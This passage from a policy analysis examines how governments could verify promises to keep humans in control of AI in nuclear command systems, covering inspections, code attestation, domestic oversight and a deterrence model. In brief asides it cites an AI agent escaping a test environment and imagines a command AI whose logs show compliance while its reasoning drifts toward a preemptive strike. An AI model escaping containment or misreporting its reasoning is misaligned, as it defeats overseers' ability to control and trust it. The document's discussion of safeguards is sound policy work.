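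### What an inspector would have to establish

A promise to keep a human in the loop holds only if every route by which software could start a launch, through any chain of components in an NC3 system, includes a person who must choose to continue. An inspector who checks 99 routes and finds a person in each has still not confirmed the promise, because there may be a hundredth without one, such as a maintenance connection that technicians use to send test messages.

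The person also needs enough time and information to refuse. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a message and sees only the program's conclusion is in the loop but cannot find an error. An inspector could therefore find a person at every step and still miss AI that shapes what commanders believe, which Shanahan (2026) again ranked as the first danger in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*.

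Exercise records would be better evidence of human control than a wiring diagram. They could show how long officers had to decide, whether they could open the original sensor data, and how often they overruled a program that trainers had deliberately set up to give wrong answers. But a government could stage a good exercise for visitors, and officers might behave differently in a real crisis.

An inspector's findings could also become outdated overnight if engineers replaced the program. Even an update that leaves the launch software unchanged can weaken human control. If a new version of the warning display hides the raw radar data by default, or takes three minutes longer to produce an assessment, the officer still has to approve the message but is less able to judge it.

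### Why the methods for counting missiles do not carry over

Arms control inspectors can measure the neutrons a missile gives off, but no comparable measurement reveals whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, illustrate the difference with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so specialists built a detector that could distinguish them by their neutrons, with little disruption to the missile base. Trained experts on both sides could check the neutron count against an objective standard, but methods for reading a neural network's inner workings are not yet good enough to convince all the experts.

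A launch computer looks the same whether its program waits for human approval or proceeds without it, and an engineer might switch between the two in a minute. A new missile silo, by contrast, takes months to build, and a satellite can photograph it during that time.

Random inspections can also be less likely to catch a broken promise of human control than a breach of a limit on missile numbers. Cheating on numbers usually requires many violations to be worthwhile, but a single hidden connection that bypasses the launch crews may be enough to break the promise. Suppose a country hides 50 banned missiles, one at each of 50 sites, and inspectors visit 50 of its 1,000 possible sites at random. They have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one missile. If the country has instead hidden one bypass at one site, the same 50 visits have a 5 percent chance of finding it, and inspectors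 would have to visit 930 sites for a 93 percent chance.

These invented numbers exaggerate the difference somewhat. A reliable automatic launch system would need sensors, links to many weapons, tests and maintenance staff, and any of those could reveal it. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, and the Western public did not learn about it until the early 1990s. Foreign intelligence services could watch its command missiles fly in tests, but the flight would have looked the same whether a crew or a computer had started it.

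Biological weapons may be a closer parallel than missiles. Fujimoto and Benz blame the lack of a formal inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention on the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the many peaceful uses of the same equipment. They expect military AI to be even harder to inspect, because software is intangible and changes quickly. Nuclear command is easier to inspect in one respect, since only nine governments have such systems and they run them at a limited number of places, but it is also much more secret than a vaccine factory.

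### The transparency paradox

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two governments had other differences, and the treaty they agreed on did not ban underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks. Access that reassures a rival can also show it where to attack, a problem that the scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have described in general terms and that War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* explains using this history.

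The problem is especially severe for NC3 because of the always/never requirement, under which weapons must always launch when ordered and never launch without an order. To confirm that no weapon can launch without an order, an inspector would want to know how crews recognize a genuine order, which people must approve it and what happens if one link fails. The same information would help an enemy stop a genuine order from getting through. AI makes this worse, since examining a warning model closely enough to judge its reliability would also reveal how to fool it.

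José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender calls this kind of problem a transparency paradox in "Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control", an article in the December 2025 issue of *Arms Control Today*. The more AI a government adds to its nuclear systems, the more reassurance its rivals want, and the more an inspection could expose. Kimball refers readers to the article when he proposes his firebreaks. A simple rule, such as keeping warning software disconnected from launch authority, should ease the paradox because inspectors could look for a connection between two machines without learning how either one works.

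*Proving the Negative* proposes a more general remedy called "filterability". Governments should design a check so that inspectors can get the answer to the agreed question separately from other information about the facility, and so that the inspected country can see what the inspectors collected and kept. The neutron detector came close to this because it could identify a missile without anyone taking the warhead apart. The article is about large AI training runs, not nuclear command, and even for training runs it treats filterability as unproven against a determined state.

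Some governments may not want to reassure others that humans control their nuclear weapons. In an experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, more than 100 British members of Parliament and over 1,000 citizens read about a Russian attack on Estonia and a nuclear threat against NATO. When an automated system controlled the threatened strike, citizens were over 13 percent more likely to believe Russia would carry it out, and the legislators were about 9 percent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defense, according to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*. Most participants did not change their position, but a government could still gain something by pretending to have an automated system, and an honest inspection would expose the pretense.

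### What governments could tell one another

The least demanding proposals would require governments only to make statements. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the political principle of human control into operational safeguards, and most of these proposals are early steps toward that.

**Published doctrine** would explain which steps of a launch need a person and who that person is. Resolution 80/23 asks for something like this. The doctrine would be evidence of what a government was prepared to defend in public, and legislators and officials could quote it. Outsiders could also notice when it changed, as they did when Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum. But it would be weak evidence, because a government would reveal almost no secrets by publishing it. A cheating government could publish an admirable doctrine and put the exceptions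 in a classified annex.

If two governments exchanged their definitions of human control, they could see whether they had promised the same thing, and either would find it harder to invent an excuse later. The exchange would not reveal anything about their systems. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists how to define human control and what counts as oversight among the open questions.

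Abstract definitions would probably produce more disputes like those at the UN. It might work better to give each government the same short list of imaginary systems and ask which ones its promise forbids. A program that launches unless an officer presses a stop key would be a good test of Russia's broad idea of control. Officials could give false answers, but they would not have to describe any real system.

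**Notification of incidents** would provide stronger evidence, because governments rarely invent embarrassing failures. A 1971 agreement already requires the United States and Russia to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference and this could create a risk of nuclear war. A new rule could require the same when an AI program wrongly reports an attack or exceeds its permissions. After several reports, a rival might learn whether people caught the errors and how quickly.

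A country that reported nothing might have had no failures or might have hidden them. The reports would also reveal more secret information than the other statements countries might exchange. For example, an enemy could learn something about how to cause another false alarm from a report that satellites had mistaken sunlight for missiles. A government could reduce this risk by waiting until engineers had fixed the fault, but the other side would then not get the report during the crisis, when it would be most useful.

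**Expert groups**, such as the standing group Kimball proposes, could question a government and compare its answers over the years. The European Leadership Network also recommends unofficial technical talks, including on practical ways to assure human oversight. The network's *Firebreaks* describes its joint project with the Arms Control Association and a research lab at Berkeley to draw up a menu of specific safeguards.

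Experts can recognize an evasive answer that a diplomat would miss. If a delegation said that its warning software was "fully tested" but could not explain how it would notice a faulty update, they would learn something even if nobody had lied. But experts could discuss only what their governments allowed, and the people who know most about a launch system are the least likely to get permission to travel. Each detailed answer would also risk accidentally revealing a weakness.

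### What governments could show one another

**Demonstrations on non-sensitive systems** would let a country show foreign officers how it keeps people in control without revealing its real systems. Engineers might build a mock command post, feed it a false missile warning and let the officers watch how the software presents the evidence and what happens if nobody responds. The engineers could then update the software and repeat the test. The officers would learn whether the host understood the problem, and both sides could practice a method of inspection.

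The demonstration would be poor evidence about the real command post, where the software or its settings might be different. It could even mislead visitors if they were impressed by a model that the host never intended to use. But the host would choose what to include, so it could limit the secrets it revealed.

Physical separation of warning software from launch systems would be easier to inspect than a program's behavior. Inspectors could trace cables, look for radio equipment and confirm that the warning and launch computers were not connected. Separation also protects against software that behaves unexpectedly. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The case supports limiting what AI tools can reach instead of relying on assurances about how they will behave,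 though it does not show that a language model could get into a nuclear command system.

A determined government could store a cable and connect the two systems in a crisis, or build the forbidden link at an undeclared site. It could also comply literally and still defeat the purpose. For example, an officer might type each recommendation from the warning computer into the launch system without questioning it. The two machines would be separate and a person would have to act, but that person would only be relaying the computer's recommendations. Inspectors would need exercise records to detect this.

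Letting foreigners visit working command posts would seriously compromise secrecy, because they would learn the layout, the equipment and perhaps the location. A government could reveal less by inviting them to a single site and promising that the others were the same, but this would be weaker proof. Separation also has a military drawback, because people would have to pass on information that a network could send at once.

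**Technical attestation of code** is the only proposal here that deals directly with updates. A computer can calculate a short string of characters, called a digest, from any program. Changing one character of the program produces a different digest. Inspectors could record the digest of the approved launch software and install a sealed device that recalculated it every day. If the digest stayed the same, the software on that computer had not changed. The digest would reveal almost nothing about the code.

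A matching digest would confirm that the program had not changed, but not that it was safe. Inspectors who had never read the code would not know what the program did. If they read it once at the start, they could link the digest to code they understood, but the owner would have to show them one of its best-kept secrets. Even full access to a neural network might not be enough for them to tell whether it was safe.

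Attestation also covers only the computers that have the device, so it would miss a second launch computer in the next room. The device would itself be a security risk, and few governments would let a rival help install electronics beside their nuclear launch equipment. Each legitimate repair would also change the digest, so the other side would learn how often engineers changed the software and perhaps when they had found a flaw. *Proving the Negative* warns of a similar problem with AI laboratories, whose harmless-looking reports could reveal the timing of their experiments. A rival could store such reports and learn more from them later with better tools.

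Fujimoto and Benz want governments to agree on which parts of a military AI system they could share for inspection, such as its code, training data, logs and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Logs seem the least sensitive of these, but they can be trusted only if the AI cannot influence them. The researchers imagine a command system whose logs show perfect compliance while its actual reasoning ignores an ally's confirmation and moves toward a preemptive strike. A simple recorder that the AI could not alter would help, though it would record the system's actions without explaining them.

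In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Townhall, 2026), a former US nuclear planner calls inspection of every line of code a "fantasy" and wants treaties to focus on observable behavior, deployments and prohibited missions. That is sensible for weapons that armies use in the open, but it helps less with nuclear command, because a machine might show no unusual behavior before it launched without approval.

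The table summarizes the proposals. Its entries on secrecy are rough judgments, because no nuclear-armed state has published an estimate of how much secrecy it would lose under any of these measures.

| Proposal | Evidence it yields | What a cheating state could still hide | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What a government will defend in public, and when that changes | Secret exceptions and actual practice | Very low |
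| Exchanges of definitions | Whether two promises forbid the same systems | Whether the state has such a system | Very low |
| Notification of incidents | Real failures and how people responded | Any failure it does not report | Medium; may reveal how to cause a false alarm |
| Expert groups | Consistency over time and quality of explanations | Anything the experts may not discuss | Low to medium |
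| Demonstrations on non-sensitive systems | Whether engineers know how to keep a person in control | Different software or settings in the real system | Low |
| Physical separation | Absence of a link at the places inspectors visit | Links elsewhere, links added later, officers who merely relay the output | High at working sites, lower at a sample site |
| Technical attestation of code | Whether the software on a particular computer has changed | Unsafe code that stays the same; other computers | High if inspectors read the code or install devices |

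Combining these measures would help, because a government that cheated would have to keep several false accounts consistent. A government could publish its definition of human control, demonstrate a system that fits it and let inspectors check one real site for forbidden connections. Its rivals would then have better evidence than they have now, but they would still know little about how much time and information a president would have in a crisis, which is probably the least verifiable part of the promise.

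### Checks inside the United States

Domestic overseers avoid much of the transparency paradox, because an American auditor with the right clearance can read launch software without revealing it to Russia. But the auditor may lack the independence, skill or access to find a fault, and people outside the government may not learn enough to press for a remedy.

The broadest check is the **fail-safe review**. In the defense act for fiscal 2022, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to set up an independent advisory committee to review the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems. The October 2022 posture review said the work would cover NC3 and the systems that warn of and assess an attack. It aims to find ways to prevent unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken nuclear use, including use after a false warning, according to *The Fail-Safe Review* by the Nuclear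 Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that had campaigned for such a review since early 2020.

The model for the new review was one from the early 1990s, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead an independent committee on nuclear command and control. The government later made improvements that the committee had identified. Nobody had conducted a similar review in the three decades before Congress ordered the new one.

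The Nuclear Threat Initiative's account of the new review gives no findings or budget, so there is little basis for judging how thorough the review was. Much of the result would have to be secret anyway. According to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022*, the same defense act also ordered an independent research center to complete a study by March 1, 2023, covering nuclear command and control over the next 10 and 30 years. Both mandates date from 2021, before language models became common in government offices.

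In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues that AI may undermine earlier reviewers' assumptions that systems would behave largely as designed, that human judgment would remain central and that engineers could test a technology adequately. She wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new kind of review that takes AI into account. No state would have to open a command post to foreigners, but a government could announce a review and then ignore its results.

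The Pentagon also has to assess its own nuclear command and control system. The 2021 text of the US Code on Justia requires the responsible officials to report the results, including any gaps, to the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Weapons Council by December 1 of each even-numbered year. If that rule is still in force, a report was due this week. Another section on Justia, *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system*, requires a yearly assessment of how well the system could withstand cyberattacks. These assessments may well find technical faults, but the officials report within their own department, and an AI program that is secure against cyberattacks can still give bad advice.

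Congress used to have a more direct source of information, because the Secretary of Defense had to notify the defense committees of an anomaly in the national leadership's NC3 system within 14 days of learning about it. Congress removed that duty from its place in the code in 2022, according to the notes on CustomsMobile, though a similar duty may exist elsewhere in the law. A similar rule for AI would give Congress the kind of evidence that an incident agreement would give a foreign government, without the same risk to secrecy.

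**Classified briefings** give a few legislators regular access to nuclear plans. The Secretary must brief the defense committees by March 15 each year on the strategy, plans and options for using nuclear weapons, according to FedLexGraph's *Nuclear Posture*. The rule does not mention software, so a member would have to think to ask whether an AI program had helped choose the targets. The member would then have to judge the answer with limited technical help and could not discuss it in public.

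Congress can make briefings harder to avoid by making spending conditional on them. Liang (2026) reports that the fiscal 2026 defense act did this with some spending, which depends on the start of annual briefings about the recommendations of a commission on US strategic posture. Congress could do the same for briefings on AI in NC3. The act also lets the Nuclear Weapons Council review the military services' plans and budgets every year, so one body could in principle examine the weapons and their delivery systems together, although five of its six members are senior Pentagon officials.

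The Pentagon's inspector general can audit secret programs and interview the people who run them. But the Secretary of Defense can legally stop an audit that involves sensitive operational plans if national security requires it, although Congress must be told. Nuclear command is an obvious candidate for that exception. The inspector general's independence is also limited. President Trump dismissed the holder of the office and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025.

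The **Government Accountability Office** is further from the president's control because it works for Congress. Its October 2026 review found weak monitoring plans in some military AI projects, none of them described as nuclear. Fujimoto and Benz also cite its 2025 advice on the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services, which includes integrating NC3. The auditors recommended a framework to guide investment and measure progress, a way to share lessons, and work on the main obstacles. If the Pentagon lacked a good way to measure progress on that network, it probably also had trouble tracing how an AI tool on the conventional side might influence a nuclear decision.

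Independent testing would come closest to checking whether people keep real control. The Senate committee's draft defense act would require autonomous weapons and military AI to let operators intervene, give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how a system selected its targets. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to make sure the systems work as expected. This would add to the office's work, but according to the Arms Control Association, the administration has asked Congress to cut its funding by two-thirds.

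Good domestic checks would give foreign governments some reassurance, especially if members of Congress from both parties saw the classified results and said publicly that they were satisfied. China and Russia might reasonably discount such a statement, since American legislators would be vouching for American weapons. The United States would have even less reason to trust a Chinese or Russian review, because neither country has an independent legislature or audit office that could contradict its leaders on nuclear weapons.

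## Whether governments keep promises that nobody can check

Foreigners who cannot inspect a nuclear command system have to judge whether the government has its own reasons to keep people in control. Most governments have one, since few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. But that gives them a reason to keep only part of the promise, and it is weakest where leaders fear that an enemy could kill them before they gave an order.

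### Why leaders might keep the promise anyway

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives reasons to expect restraint. Leaders avoid limiting their options in a crisis because they want to decide for themselves whether to escalate. Commanders want full control of their most destructive weapons, and they are slow to trust unproven software. If this is right, the promise needs no outside enforcement, because a government would behave the same way without it.

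Some governments seem to want humans in control of nuclear weapons whether or not they have promised it. In 2016, six years before the first of the current pledges, the general in charge of US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles said the new B-21 bomber should have a crew because "I like the man in the loop." The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign of a move toward automated nuclear command in India in the short to medium term, because Indian politicians guard their control of nuclear weapons closely.

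However, a leader can replace officers with software and still make the launch decision himself. If he suspects that launch crews might refuse an order, replacing them would give him more control. Horowitz thinks autocrats may take more risks with AI because many of them distrust their own soldiers. A leader's wish to stay in charge therefore gives him a reason to keep a promise that a human will make the decision, but little reason to keep a promise that humans will help carry it out or check the warning that leads to it.

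A more familiar objection is that leaders may fear decapitation, a first strike that kills them. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war can't keep control of the decision anyway, and may prefer automated retaliation to none at all. Horowitz expects governments to take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are that their forces could survive a first strike and hit back. He names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as countries that might be tempted to automate. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the blunter argument that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not.

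Horowitz admits that there is too little evidence to test his claim. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear torpedoes and bombers is consistent with the claim, but an uncrewed weapon can still require a human order.

### A small model of the temptation

Automation appeals to a government when the deterrence it expects to gain outweighs the added risk of an accidental launch. Let s be the amount by which automation lowers the yearly chance of an enemy first strike, and L the harm from such a strike. Let q be the added yearly chance of an accidental launch, and C the harm from such a launch. Automation appeals when sL is greater than qC.

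The numbers below are invented. Suppose the enemy's yearly chance of striking first is 1 percent multiplied by the chance that the strike would go unanswered. Suppose automation adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accidental launch. An accidental launch would probably bring retaliation, so it and an enemy first strike each count as 100 units of harm.

| | Secure arsenal | Middling arsenal | Insecure arsenal |
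|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of retaliation without automation | 98% | 85% | 40% |
| Chance of retaliation with automation | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| Drop in the yearly chance of a first strike (s) | 0.01 points | 0.12 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected gain (sL) | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss from accidents (qC) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Does automation appeal? | No | Barely | Yes |

A promise of human control gives a government more to lose by automating. If the government would lose 2 when caught breaking the promise, and rivals had a 5 percent chance of finding out each year, the expected loss from automating would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. Only the government with the middling arsenal would change its decision. The secure government would not have automated anyway, and the insecure one would still go ahead.

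These results depend on what leaders believe about accidents. Horowitz writes that people often overestimate how well a technology works early in its life. If the secure government believed the accident risk was 1 in 10,000 when it was really 1 in 1,000, its expected loss would seem to be 0.01, the same as its expected gain, so even that government might be tempted.

An insecure government also has alternatives to full automation. Suppose a bunker crew that could order retaliation after the leaders' deaths would raise the chance of retaliation from 40 to 85 percent and add only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident. The net benefit would be 0.45 minus 0.01, or 0.44, compared with 0.4 for full automation. This may be roughly why the Soviet military, which feared decapitation, kept a crew in Perimeter. Better submarines or mobile missiles could further reduce the temptation to automate.

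Kimball sees a danger in AI that tracks a rival's mobile missiles and submarines, and that danger would also give the rival more reason to automate. Horowitz doubts that tracking will work that well. A mobile launcher can move before a weapon reaches it, and watching submarines across an ocean would take a huge number of sensors. But a nervous government might act before it knew whether the tracking worked.

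A system cannot deter an enemy that has never heard of it. Field quotes the line from *Dr. Strangelove* that a doomsday machine loses its whole point if its owner keeps it secret. In the model, s falls to zero unless the enemy at least suspects that the system exists. A government that automated in order to deter an enemy would therefore have to hint that it had broken its promise. It might still build a secret system for other reasons, such as to feel less pressure to fire on an uncertain warning.

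### Three earlier promises

The 1991 cuts in tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent. On September 27, 1991, President George H.W. Bush promised to bring home and destroy America's short-range, ground-launched nuclear weapons. He also promised that surface ships and attack submarines would no longer carry tactical nuclear weapons in normal circumstances. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, extended them in January 1992.

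Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* points out that the promises were political, not legal, and came with no means of verification. The leaders made them in speeches, and the two governments never precisely defined the weapons covered.

The United States finished withdrawing its weapons in 1992 and destroying them in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Russia's actions are much harder to establish. Even the size of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons. By 2017 Russia had about 1,850 nonstrategic weapons, which implies very large cuts whichever estimate is right.

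Russia released little information to support its claims. In 2005 the State Department complained that Moscow had not publicly accounted for several types of weapon, including nuclear artillery shells and mines. A US report from about 2022 found that Russia was keeping its promises, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. That finding is somewhat surprising, since Gorbachev had promised to eliminate nuclear warheads for tactical missiles and Russia has since fielded the Iskander, a short-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead.

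Both governments wanted these cuts for their own reasons. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* describes control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as a paramount concern in Moscow as the Soviet state fell apart. The case supports the idea that governments keep unchecked promises that suit them, but it is weaker evidence of what they do when promises become inconvenient.

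The United States also continued to judge Russia's conduct without inspections. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "adherence" for promises that are not legally binding and "compliance" for treaties. Officials assess both using intelligence, public sources and what the other government tells them. They could assess promises of human control the same way, though they would have less to observe than with artillery shells.

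That attention can fade. The U.S. Department of State's 2023 edition referred readers to a separate report for the 1991 promises. The 2025 edition lists no chapter on those promises or on human control of nuclear weapons, although it covers the year in which Biden and Xi made their statement. Officials may have put findings on either subject in the secret annexes.

**The 1994 agreement on targeting** is a closer parallel because it concerned a computer setting. In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that by May 30 their countries would stop aiming long-range nuclear missiles at each other in day-to-day operations. The United States gave some missiles targets in the open ocean and left others with no target.

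Neither government could check the other, because a missile looks the same whatever target its computer holds. There is no well-known public evidence that either side broke the agreement, but keeping it required almost no sacrifice, because crews could restore the old targets within minutes, perhaps much faster. Clinton liked to tell audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at America's children. As far as anyone knows he was right, but Russia would soon have retargeted them in a crisis.

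The agreement still had some value, because an American missile launched by accident would probably have come down in the sea. A promise of human control could similarly reduce the risk of an accident in peacetime, but do little in a crisis if the government already had an automatic mode it could switch on. The promise would be much more useful if it kept governments from building such a mode, since building one would take years.

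**China's no-first-use pledge** has lasted longest. On October 16, 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. It has repeated the promise ever since. No inspector has checked it, and it is hard to see what one would look for, since almost any missile that can retaliate can also strike first.

Outsiders have looked at whether China's forces fit its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. For decades they mostly did, because China had few missiles that could reach the United States and apparently stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which would be a poor arrangement for a surprise attack. The fact that China has never used a nuclear weapon is much weaker evidence, because no other country has used one since 1945 either.

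China's nuclear forces now fit its no-first-use pledge less well. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) expect China's arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. China is also moving toward launching on warning of an attack. Launching on a correct warning could be consistent with the pledge, but if the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first while believing it had kept its word. A government could likewise break a promise of human control while believing it had kept it.

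The Soviet Union made a no-first-use pledge in 1982, and most Western governments did not believe it. Documents from East German archives later suggested that Warsaw Pact planners had continued to prepare for early nuclear strikes. Russia openly dropped the pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces were in decline. Outsiders had no way to verify the Soviet pledge, and Soviet forces gave them very little reason to believe it. China's pledge was also impossible to verify, but its forces gave outsiders some reason to believe it.

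### What a government could gain from an automated threat

The model covers only protection against a first strike, but a government might also automate to frighten others into giving way. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, raised the possibility that states would automate launch procedures, or threaten to, because they thought it would give them an advantage over adversaries.

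A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can hit back is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. A computer does not take that into account unless someone programs it to. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) compare automation to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. They tested this idea in three experiments on British citizens and legislators.

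All three used the same story, set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Humans control the launch in one version, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. The citizens each read one version, and the members of Parliament read both in random order.

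| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change, about 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to back down | Up | No clear change | Support for defying Putin fell about 9 points |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No clear change |

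In the first experiment, 20 percent of citizens strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent who strongly opposed defying the ordinary one. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported defying Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected an automated threat to increase support for military spending, which would have been a disadvantage for Russia, but they found no significant effect.

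Automation made the legislators more willing to back down, which is odd because it did not make them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the legislators may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. The legislators may also have thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, and the sample was small.

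The experiments probably overstate what a real government would gain from automating its threats. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat and, in one version, had also confirmed that Putin had switched the system on. In reality, Russia would be unlikely to share the code, and its rivals might suspect a bluff. The threat in the story was also meant to protect a conquest. Automation would probably add less to a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack, which most people already find believable, unless they thought the attack would kill everyone able to order a response.

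*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a preprint on the public experiments, reports that explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than ambiguous ones. A government that only hinted at automation, to avoid openly breaking its promise, might therefore make a less effective threat. Russia had not yet promised human control when the experiments took place. If Putin now made the threat in the story, he would contradict what his government told the Nonproliferation Treaty conference in 2026.

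Schwartz and Horowitz therefore want a binding multilateral ban on automated launch, which each country would also write into its own law, even though they think compliance might be impossible to verify. A formal commitment would raise the penalty for breaking the promise. In the model, doubling the penalty for getting caught would raise the insecure government's expected loss from 0.2 to 0.3, still below its expected gain of 0.5. A treaty could deter more governments than a speech does, but probably not the most insecure ones.

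### The record on AI so far

In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the Biden-era promise to keep a human in the loop, according to the Arms Control Association. The administration could have quietly let the promise lapse, so repeating it shows that the public assurance can survive a change of party.

It shows less about whether the promise restrains anyone. The United States has submarines that could retaliate after almost any first strike, so it resembles the secure government in the model and gives up very little by promising. Washington also dropped the promise from the Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, while keeping it as national policy.

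Then on June 5, Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum whose framework had turned the promise into an order to US agencies. His administration had just repeated the promise, so the rescission shows that a public assurance does not protect the internal rule that carries it out. The loss matters most for warning and assessment, because a president's wish to keep the final decision does little to protect them.

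The rescission did not break the promise, since officers can keep a human in the loop without a published order. But the administration made its May statement while the old rule was still in force, so the statement is limited evidence of policy since the rescission. Officials could provide stronger evidence by repeating the promise now and explaining which instructions carry it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* notes that Congress can oversee political commitments as well as treaties, so its members could ask officials to do both.

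The other governments' records are even shorter. Russia made its promise only in spring 2026, and the countries that made the current promises have not had a nuclear crisis with one another since. The governments with the strongest reasons to automate have promised the least. North Korea has promised nothing, and Pakistan has only endorsed the principle. If governments mostly promise what they already intend to do, even a long record of kept promises would be little evidence of how much the promises affected their behavior.
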